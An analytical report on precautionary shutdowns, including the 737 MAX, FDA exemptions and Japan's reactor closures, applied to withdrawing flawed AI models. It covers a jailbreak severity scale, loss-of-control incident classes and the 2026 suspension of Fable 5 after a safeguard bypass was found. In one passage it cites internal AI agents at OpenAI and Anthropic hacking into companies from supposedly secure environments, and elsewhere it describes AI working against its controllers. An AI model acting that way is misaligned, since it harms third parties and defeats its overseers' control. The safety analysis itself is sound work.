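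Since January 2025, decisions about power shutoffs have shifted toward caution. Southern California Edison reports 14 shutoffs in 2025 and attributes part of the growth in customers affected to lower tolerance for risk in its thresholds. For some circuits near towns, its newer rules allow a shutoff based on a forecast, before the wind reaches the usual level. Some of this caution has meant poor warning for customers. In January 2025, the company sometimes cut power so quickly that people received no notice.

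### The 737 MAX after the first crash

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether other planes of that model could keep flying while Boeing repaired the flaw.

On 7 November, the agency issued a directive to pilots, but the planes kept flying. It also estimated the danger with its standard method for airliners, the Transport Aircraft Risk Assessment Methodology. The agency found that the unmodified system could cause 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's service life, FlightGlobal reported when Congress released the analysis a year later. Gizmodo Australia puts that life at 30 to 45 years, which works out to a crash every two to three years.

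The directive warned of a possible "impact with terrain" and referred crews to existing procedures, according to the House Transportation Committee (2019). Aerospace America (2019) noted that it did not mention MCAS. The directive also set no date after which unrepaired planes had to stop flying.

The agency was relying on the pilots. It concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). During those seconds, crews would face what the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called a "cacophony" of alarms and alerts. Any crash estimate based on that figure is very sensitive to it. The crash rate is a hundredth of the malfunction rate if one crew in 100 fails, but ten times as many planes crash with the same software if one in ten does.

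An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive. The two accidents killed 346 people. If crashes happened at random at the estimated rate, the chance of one in any four-month period would have been roughly 10% to 15%. The chance that winter should have been even lower, because the estimate covered a fleet that Boeing had mostly yet to build. Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, had 34 of the planes at the time and later had 246 more on firm order. Together with what investigators learned about the crews' task, the early crash is strong evidence, though not proof, that the estimate was too low.

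The time scale also made the danger look less urgent. The figure of fifteen crashes covered the fleet's whole life, several decades, but the FAA had to decide about the months before a repair. Long control times make an outage look trivial in the same way. Even spread over decades, fifteen crashes was an alarming number. DeFazio asked why the agency hadn't grounded the planes once it had the analysis, and it is hard to think of a good answer.

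The FAA was poorly placed to check the assumption about pilots. The House Transportation Committee found that the officials who set the training requirements didn't learn until after the first crash that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016. Boeing had a financial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It had promised to pay Southwest $1 million for each plane delivered if pilots couldn't switch freely between the old and new models. The committee estimated that requiring simulator training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with that one customer.

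The risk method estimates accidents but doesn't compare them with the harm from cancelled flights. Later events give some idea of how much disruption a grounding would have caused. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, and in December 2019 its administrator was still saying that the planes would not fly again until the following year, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Airlines lost money and passengers lost flights, but other aircraft were good substitutes and air travel continued. An early grounding would have saved the 157 people on the second plane.

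A later review by the US National Academies recommended broad changes to the risk method. One critic quoted by The Columbian complained that the FAA had refused to discuss the data behind its 737 MAX estimate with the reviewers. The agency replied that it welcomed outside scrutiny.

### Medicines from banned factories

Unlike airlines, which could find other planes, a hospital may have nowhere else to buy a cancer drug. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds serious failings at a foreign factory, it can ban imports from it. If the ban would create or worsen a shortage, the agency may exempt particular drugs so the factory can keep supplying them to American patients.

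The news organisation ProPublica counted at least 150 drugs or ingredients that the FDA had let in this way from factories with problems such as mould, foul water and fraudulent testing. It compiled the count from hundreds of FDA lists of barred factories, published over more than 15 years. In 2023, the FDA announced bans on two factories run by the Indian company Intas and at the same time granted them more than 50 exemptions, the widest use of exemptions that ProPublica found.

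Exemptions can last for years, as they did at Sun Pharma's plant in Halol, India. The FDA banned the plant's products in late 2022 but exempted more than a dozen drugs. Five were still exempt in mid-2025, including doxorubicin for cancer, temozolomide for brain tumours and a muscle relaxant used in surgery. ProPublica reported that the FDA didn't return to the factory for two and a half years. When inspectors did return, in June 2025, they found unsafe conditions again, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA tolerated contaminated drug shipments for almost a decade*.

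The agency's main conditions were that companies put exempted drugs through extra quality tests and bring in outside experts to oversee the work. The FDA and several former officials told ProPublica they believed the drugs were safe. Intas described a "phased" release of its exempted drugs and said it never shipped some because the FDA had found other suppliers.

That last detail suggests that the agency kept looking for substitutes after granting the exemptions, as it should have. But it also means that some exemptions covered drugs that patients could get elsewhere, so for those drugs the argument from shortage was weak or no longer true. The case for keeping a faulty supplier has to be made for each drug separately, because the lack of another source of temozolomide doesn't justify accepting a tablet from the same supplier that three other factories make.

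The main criticism, from ProPublica's reporting, is that once the exemptions began, the FDA didn't regularly test the exempted drugs or actively monitor reports of harm to patients. Companies recalled some of the drugs. The conditions may have caught some bad batches, but the agency wasn't collecting the evidence to show how many got through. It also didn't tell doctors or patients which drugs came from banned factories. A doctor who knew might have chosen a different treatment where one existed, so the secrecy deprived some patients of substitutes that were available.

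Senators also attacked the practice. In a statement to ProPublica, one objected that the FDA was letting drugs in "simply because they're on a shortage list". This overlooks patients, such as those in the middle of chemotherapy, whose drug has no other source. For them, a small risk of a bad dose can easily be better than no dose. The exemptions for such drugs may well have been right, but the FDA has published no comparison of the two harms that would let anyone check. MPR News (2025) reported that the factories of both companies were still under import bans as of June 2025.

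### Deaths from dearer electricity in Japan

In Japan, shutting down nuclear reactors caused harm. After the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, the country's reactors went out of service one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. Two ran again in 2012 and 2013, but no reactor restarted under new safety rules until August 2015.

Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead. Electricity became more expensive, and some people heated their homes less in winter. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, and more than 4,500 across the country.

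The study relies on electricity prices having risen by different amounts in different places. Hokkaido and the Kansai region had got 44% of their electricity from nuclear power, while Okinawa had got none. From January 2011 to December 2014, household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 14% in Okinawa. The power companies needed government permission for each increase, so prices jumped on different dates, and the study could compare cities before and after each jump.

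Neidell and colleagues estimated that a 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%, after a delay of around two months because people learned the new price from their bills. The response was clearer in winter than in summer. Using monthly deaths and hourly temperatures, they also found that one extra day below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.67% compared with a day at 15 to 19°C.

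The last step tests whether cold kills more people when electricity is expensive. In simplified form, the equation is:

log M = αT + δ log P + λ(T × log P) + controls

M is the death rate, T is the number of hours in a temperature range, and P is the price of electricity. The controls include city, season and year. A positive λ means that the same cold hour is deadlier when electricity costs more. λ was positive and statistically significant only for hours below freezing. In the 21 cities, an estimated 320 of about 1,683 cold-related deaths a year were attributable to higher prices, or 1,280 over four years.

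The national figure of just over 4,500 is much less certain. It comes from dividing 1,280 by 0.28, because the 21 cities hold 28% of Japan's population. This assumes that the rest of the country has the same weather and responds to prices the same way. But Sapporo, in the north, had about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, compared with 43 in the cities around Tokyo, and northern households more often heat with kerosene or gas. Neidell and colleagues repeated the analysis without the northern regions and the effect remained. This supports the claim that prices mattered, but not the assumption that the whole country resembles the sample.

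He and Tanaka also found extra deaths after the reactors closed, but in hot weather and as a result of campaigns to save energy. Neidell and colleagues, who discuss that paper, found no significant effect in hot weather and suggest that campaigns influenced summer electricity use more than prices did. Both papers could be right, in which case Neidell and colleagues' study of prices misses part of the harm. It also leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra coal, oil and gas would have caused.

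The argument is weakest when it compares deaths from high prices with deaths from the accident itself. The paper notes that high prices killed more people than the accident did, an estimated 4,500 against a projected 130 from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. But closing the other reactors could only reduce the chance of another accident, since the first had already happened. To break even on deaths alone, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years, or eliminate a 10% chance of one that killed 45,000 people. Those odds look too high for reactors in general, but they might not for a badly sited plant in an earthquake zone, and the paper doesn't estimate the risk.

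Neidell and colleagues acknowledge that a meltdown can be catastrophic and that future accidents could kill more people than radiation from Fukushima is expected to. Their narrower conclusion, that a government which stops something as a precaution should also count the harm from stopping, still holds despite the objections. That doesn't mean Japan should have left every reactor running. The government could have reduced the harm from shutting them down by subsidising winter heating, much as preparation can reduce the damage from an emergency AI shutdown.

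### What the better decisions had in common

California's shutoffs are the soundest of the four, partly because the power companies know a good deal about the hazard. They have decades of fire and weather records, and each shutoff ends with an inspection that adds to them. The damage reports will eventually reveal a wrong threshold. The FAA had only one crash to work from and an untested figure for pilots, while the FDA let drugs through for years without collecting the data it needed to calculate a rate. Japan closed reactors whose individual risks differed, with no published comparison of the deaths from closing them and the deaths from running them.

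An independent judge matters most when the hazard is uncertain, because uncertainty leaves more room for wishful assumptions. California's arrangement is only partly independent, because the company chooses the weights, runs the calculation and makes the decision before the regulator sees it. Still, a company executive has to vouch for the report, and the public can read it. Outsiders learned of the FAA's analysis nine months after the second crash, so they could not have corrected its assumption before the crash. The FDA judged its own exemptions and kept most of them from the public.

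The cases differ most in whether the decision had a deadline. A power shutoff ends when the wind drops and crews have checked the line, usually within days. The FAA and the FDA had no comparable deadline forcing them to reconsider. Without an end date, a temporary permission to run something faulty continues by default, and the supplier has less reason to fix it quickly. A decision to stop can also continue by default. Most of Japan's reactors stayed off for years while prices rose, although the country could have reviewed after each winter whether to restart the safest ones.

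The conditions on continued use varied widely in quality. Southern California Edison lets lines with insulated wire stay on in stronger winds because the insulation directly reduces the hazard by making a spark less likely. In its directive, the FAA left the faulty software in place and asked pilots to cope with it. Extra drug testing falls in between, since it can stop a bad batch but does not make the factory cleaner.

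Of the four cases, the drug exemptions are the closest precedent for keeping a flawed AI model running because nothing else can do its work. They show that this argument can be reasonable and still lead to bad results in practice. A developer relying on it would need to measure the harm while the model ran, identify the uses that had no substitute, and accept permission that expired on a set date unless someone other than the developer renewed it. Whether anyone has the legal power to impose these terms on an AI company is a separate question. If the incident were only a researcher's demonstration, the developer would be in roughly the same position as the FAA in November 2018, with one alarming event and a guess about how often people would prevent another.

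## Measuring the harm from a model that stays online

An analyst scoring the option of keeping a flawed model online must estimate the harm it will do. Past harm is the easiest to count, but it is the same whether or not the developer now switches the model off, so it isn't a reason for either choice. It is useful mainly as evidence of future harm. If 40 people lost money last month to a fraud that the model helped with, a similar number will probably lose money next month unless something changes.

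The damage likely before a fix is relevant to whether the model should stay online. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of harmful events per day by the average loss per event and the number of days until the fix works. When the incident is only a finding, there are no events to count, and a clean record is weak evidence of low risk, partly because some attacks go unnoticed. Suppose 100 days pass without a serious attack. If every day carries the same independent risk, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the daily chance is below about 3%. Even if serious attacks averaged nearly four a year, more than a third of 100-day periods would have none.

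The analyst should separate expected damage that can't be undone from damage that can. A developer can refund a customer or switch a model back on after a week. Irreversible damage includes deaths, the clearest example, and the model giving a criminal a list of software flaws. Outages can cause deaths too, so the estimate of lost service needs the same separate entry.

### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

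Some harm comes from people who misuse a model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members to get past models' safeguards so they could plan attacks. Models also cause harm that no one intended, as when the bank's model misjudged its new credit applicants. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a more alarming case, in which internal agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Those agents were not on sale, but a deployed agent could in principle do the same.

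Shutting down a model that criminals are misusing prevents only some of the harm, because they can try another model or go back to ordinary hacking tools. The harm that would happen anyway is the *residual harm*. If the model itself is the source, shutting it down ends the harm, apart from whatever it has already set in motion. Its customers might move to a rival model with the same fault, but that would be a separate incident, and the rival's developer could fix the fault. An analyst who discounts for residual harm in both cases will therefore make a misbehaving model look safer to leave on than it is.

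### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers have a draft scale for one kind of misuse. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates how much a particular jailbreak would help someone attack computer systems. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic had outlined the scale's four axes a few days earlier in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where it named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in the work.

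| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
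| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, however broad or well known the jailbreak is. Output that is often wrong lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

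Assessors may raise the computed level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They may raise it because a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known ones. They may also raise it if no fix is likely soon. This last reason matters for a combined score because a slow fix increases both the harm from keeping the model online and the service lost by shutting it down, and the scale measures only the harm.

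Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time, so the jailbreak rates as severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output rates CJS-0.

Rating a model by the capability it adds beyond other available tools makes sense for a decision about one model, since withdrawing it would take nothing from an attacker who has those tools. Anthropic says several weaker models could reproduce the outputs that led to Fable 5's suspension, so the capability gain from those outputs would be rated at or near zero. But if six companies each offer a model that can find the same dangerous flaw, each can correctly point to the other five and rate its own capability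 gain at zero. No single rating would then show that attackers are much better off than if none of the six models existed.

The scale doesn't count lost service. A jailbreak gets the same level whether the model has a thousand users or hundreds of millions. That is appropriate for a measure of harm, but it means a developer can't use the level to decide whether to shut the model down. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that people are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model.

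Putting a CJS level into a combined score would take care, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 finding is 5 times as serious as a CJS-3 and 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Dividing the level by four to get a number between 0 and 1 would treat a CJS-3 as three quarters as bad as a CJS-4, when it should be a fifth as bad, or a tenth if "several" means ten. The draft doesn't specify the multiple, so an analyst has to choose one, and that choice could easily decide the result.

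The analyst also needs to know how likely an attack is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, American federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by that score, although it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. They now use a method that accounts for exploitation. The ease and discoverability axes cover some of this for jailbreaks, but they describe how readily an attack could happen, not whether attacks are happening. Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. The analyst therefore has to estimate harm separately for each deployment, which is tedious but would also show where a developer could cut off access while leaving other deployments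 running.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a rival set of axes that partly covers this gap. It adds "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. It also proposes that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry, which would give the capability-gain score a baseline that didn't come from the developer alone.

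Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks in their own models, usually by unpublished criteria, and have a reputation to protect. The rule against lowering a computed level offers some protection, but not if the developer enters low scores to begin with. Capability gain is the obvious score to understate, because a zero there ends the assessment. Ferreira reported in November 2026, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating system, which also considers scope and ease of deployment.

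### When nobody controls the system

The CJS scale starts from what an attacker gains, so it can't rate harm that a model causes by itself. Gruetzemacher sorts extreme incidents of that kind by cause. In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to control it. An *accidental* loss of control involves no such intent. For example, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to step in, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it can't agree to switch it off.

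For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and reset quickly, as when an exchange halts trading during a crash. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. An adversarial system calls for measures that people authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they lift the measures too early, the incident restarts at nearly full strength, much as an epidemic does when travel resumes before the last case has ended.

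The severity classes for responses run from 0 to 2. Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 covers wider restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions, networks or fleets of robots. Class 2 is the shutdown of critical infrastructure, and it is the only class in which Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic side effects. It would require approval from the highest political authority and extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

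Withdrawing a commercial model would normally fall in Class 0, among the mildest responses, because the developer can do it without outside help or damage to shared infrastructure. This is true even if hundreds of millions of people use the model, because the classes are based on damage to infrastructure and are too coarse to reflect what customers lose.

Under the rule Gruetzemacher proposes for moving between classes of containment, a class becomes justified when the incident's damage reaches roughly the damage that the containment would do. The rule sets no upper limit, so a worse incident can always justify a more damaging response. But it is hard to reconcile with the demand for near-certainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster 100 times as bad as the shutdown that would prevent it. The expected damage from the disaster is 10 times the damage from the shutdown. Officials who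 waited for high confidence would still leave the system running, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such confidence may not come quickly.

### What a bounded average does to catastrophe

A resilience score handles that kind of gamble even less well. Suppose a catastrophe on the first day would hold functionality at zero for the whole control time T. The score would then be 0 instead of 1. If the catastrophe has a probability p, the expected loss is p. A complete outage of d days loses d/T, so the two count equally when:

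d = p × T

A 1% chance of permanent total loss counts the same as one day of complete outage if the control time is 100 days, and about 110 days if it is 30 years. The table gives the longest shutdown that the score would justify if shutting down removed the risk entirely.

| Chance of permanent total loss | 100 days | 1 year | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 3.7 days | 110 days |
| 0.1% | 2.4 hours | 8.8 hours | 11 days |
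| 0.01% | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 26 hours |

An analyst using a control time of 100 days would reject a two-day shutdown that eliminated a 1% chance of losing everything permanently. If the control time were 30 years, the same analyst would approve a three-month shutdown to eliminate the same danger.

If "everything" means only the model's own service, these trade-offs are not odd, because losing a product for good is worth avoiding only up to a point. The problem appears when the same number also includes harm to people. When a score multiplies harm and service, as the epidemic score does, functionality is zero both on a day when the model is switched off and on a day when everyone is dead.

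Smaller disasters barely change the score, as with deaths in the epidemic example. Suppose the harm term is the share of a population of 300 million that is still alive, and misuse of the model kills 1,000 people on the first day. Over 100 days, those deaths lower the score as much as a complete 29-second outage would. The formula therefore counts each death the same as one person going without the service for 100 days.

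Giving harm more weight fixes part of this. If the analyst raises the harm term to the power of 1,000, the 1,000 deaths count as about eight hours of outage instead of 29 seconds. But the score still can't fall below zero, and three million deaths would now bring it close to zero, so the deaths of the other 297 million people would hardly change it. A weight large enough to make ordinary disasters count also makes them hard to distinguish from the worst ones. The CJS scale has a milder form of the same problem, since anything beyond "critical" is still CJS-4.

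An analyst can avoid the ceiling by keeping deaths and other permanent harm out of the average and reporting them in their own units. Treating safety as a condition also avoids the ceiling, provided the condition limits the chance of a catastrophe, because a rule triggered only after the harm has occurred would come too late.

### Keeping the choice open

Economists have a separate argument for caution when only one of two possible mistakes can be reversed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area of uncertain value. A government that waits can still develop the land later, but if it builds now, it can't restore the wilderness if people turn out to value it more than expected. Waiting therefore has a value of its own if better information is on the way, even for a decision-maker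 who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

The same reasoning applies to a flaw that the developer is still investigating. Suppose a model has 100 days of useful life left, and there is a 10% chance that a newly reported flaw is serious. If it is, attackers will use the first week that the model stays online to extract material that does damage worth 500 days of service, and stopping the model afterwards won't help. Tests will take seven days to show whether the flaw is serious.

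Leaving the model on gives an expected value of 100 − (0.1 × 500) = 50 days of service. Switching it off for good gives 0. A developer who compares only these two options will leave it on. But pausing the model for a week of tests, then restarting it only if the flaw proves harmless, gives 0.9 × 93 = 83.7. If the developer paused for the week and restarted without learning anything, the value would be only 93 − 50 = 43. The difference between these two pauses, 40.7 days, is the quasi-option value.

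In this example, pausing the model is better than leaving it on when the possible damage exceeds the equivalent of 163 days of service. Permanent withdrawal is better than leaving it on only when the possible damage exceeds 1,000 days. Between those figures, an analyst who considers only leaving the model on or withdrawing it permanently will keep a model running that should have been paused.

The argument for pausing the model holds only if the tests take less than about 44 days. Beyond that, the lost service would make leaving the model on the better choice. The tests must also work while the model is offline, and some faults show up only in real use. Finally, the effects of the pause must be reversible. They mostly are for a drafting assistant, but if a hospital's system stops working, a patient may die, so irreversible harm can count against pausing as well as against leaving the model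 on.

### How much should the worst case count?

Calculating quasi-option value requires a rough estimate of the damage. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) examined what happens when the worst outcomes are too uncertain for any estimate to be reliable. If a loss ten times as bad is only a tenth as likely, each tenfold step in severity adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total keeps growing as the analyst includes worse cases. If a loss ten times as bad is only a hundredth as likely, each step adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total levels off at about 1.1 times the first step's contribution.

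Economists call the first pattern a fat tail. Weitzman argued that people's beliefs about extreme climate change have fat tails because a short record can't rule out very bad outcomes. He combined this with the common economic assumption that each further loss hurts more as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that there is no finite limit to how much society should give up today to protect the future. He called this result a dismal theorem, and he included runaway computer systems in his list of other possible catastrophes on this scale.

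To get a usable answer, an analyst has to cap how bad the worst case can be. Weitzman showed that the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which the data can't determine, but he didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. A resilience score has a built-in cap because the loss it assigns to a disaster can't exceed the whole control time. An analyst who picks a control time of 100 days because the figures are convenient is therefore also setting the cap, which Weitzman thought was the most important choice.

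William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those assumptions, people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction, but they don't behave that way about the risk from asteroids. In simulations with his own climate model, he also found that catastrophe required several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to act as the damage became clear.

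That last point applies only partly to AI. A developer that watches a model closely and can stop it within minutes can prevent many of the worst outcomes, which is a good reason to regard most incidents as thin-tailed. The exceptions are incidents in which the damage is beyond the developer's control before anyone notices, such as when a weapon design has already left the system.

Taken literally, the theorem doesn't always favour stopping either. If hospitals and power companies rely on the model, the losses from shutting it down could also have a fat tail, and an analyst can't rank two unlimited losses by subtracting one from the other. Comparing the chances is more useful. Suppose leaving the model on carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of some disaster, and a ten-day shutdown reduces it to 1 in 100,000. The shutdown is worth it if the disaster would be worse than about 10,100 days (28 years)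 without the model. People can judge whether it would be without agreeing on a figure for the disaster's harm.

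## What users lose when a model is withdrawn

Comparing a disaster with 28 years without a model requires a rough estimate of what users lose in a day without it. Most people who lose a model move to another, so their loss depends mainly on how good the replacement is and how quickly they switch. After Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, one researcher measured part of this loss for programmers and found that it was small, though other users may have lost much more.

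### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme that finds and fixes flaws in important software.

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary. At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at Anthropic told Axios (*How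 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

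On 26 June, the government relaxed the controls by approving the return of Mythos 5 to a first group of users. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) puts that group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, so Fable 5's return did not fully restore service for some users.

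### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

The administration's case began with the underlying model's abilities. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none had reached Mythos's level. If only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, a way past them was alarming even if its first users gained little. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

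Officials had also begun to doubt Anthropic's judgement about who should have access. The government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

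The administration says it tried to avoid the export controls. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The privacy association IAPP quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

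Anthropic denies refusing to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details of the problem, only a demand to take the model down. Bove cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both accounts could be largely true if Anthropic declined to remove the model but was willing to discuss fixing it.

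Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. On 12 June, it said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later added that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so a standard of withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

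Most of the technical evidence for Anthropic's side comes from Anthropic, including the claim that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, agree that its safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, gave the company some outside support. After reading a copy of the Amazon report supplied by Anthropic, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. None of this addresses the claim about five other companies, and Fox Business gives no details of what they found.

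Amazon's technique probably gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, based on the published evidence. It is harder to rule out that someone could have developed it into something worse. Officials had only hours to judge that risk on 12 June, although they had set the 90-minute deadline themselves.

How much users lost also depends on which side of the dispute is right. If weaker models could do the same work, honest users could switch to them easily. If Fable 5 was much more capable, it was both more dangerous if misused and harder for honest users to replace.

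### What happened to programmers' work

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment. Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub propose a change by opening a pull request, and someone with permission merges it into the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and had no recorded use of Fable 5.

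The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the merge rate of Fable 5's users fell by three points during the suspension, while the other group's fell by two. Only the extra point would count as an effect of losing the model, since whatever else happened in those weeks presumably affected both groups. The equation is:

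Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. α accounts for lasting differences between developers, γ accounts for whatever affected everyone on a given day, and ε is the remaining error. The P terms mark pull requests that Fable 5's users opened before its release (P0), during its first three days (P1) and after its return (P3). The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃, the coefficients on P1 and P3.

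The developers switched almost immediately. In the three days before the suspension, 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, under 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming test, yet the merge rate was only 1.4 points higher with Fable 5 than without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are consistent with no effect. The developers didn't slow down either, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count.

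Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades in 2026, when developers chose to move to a newer Claude model. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The two results agree, which matters because the suspension alone is a noisy test. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should have been close to zero, but it was −2.6 points. This could be chance, but it is larger than the estimated effect of the model.

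The merge rate also had little room to improve. These developers got about 92% of their pull requests merged within a week during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have added only about eight percentage points. The top of Hua's interval is a gain of about half that. Hua partly addresses this by looking at merges within one hour, which were less common, and finds no change there either.

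A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The merge rate therefore mainly reflects whether the developer was satisfied. It would not distinguish a developer who spent an afternoon correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes before merging from one who accepted Fable 5's first attempt in five minutes.

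The sample is also narrow, because it covers only public code and only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. When Hua included every pull request by the same developers, the effect was +0.5 points. Counting each developer equally raised it to +3.6, with an interval from +0.1 to +7.1. That was the only version with a statistically significant gain, so a typical developer may have lost somewhat more than the headline figure.

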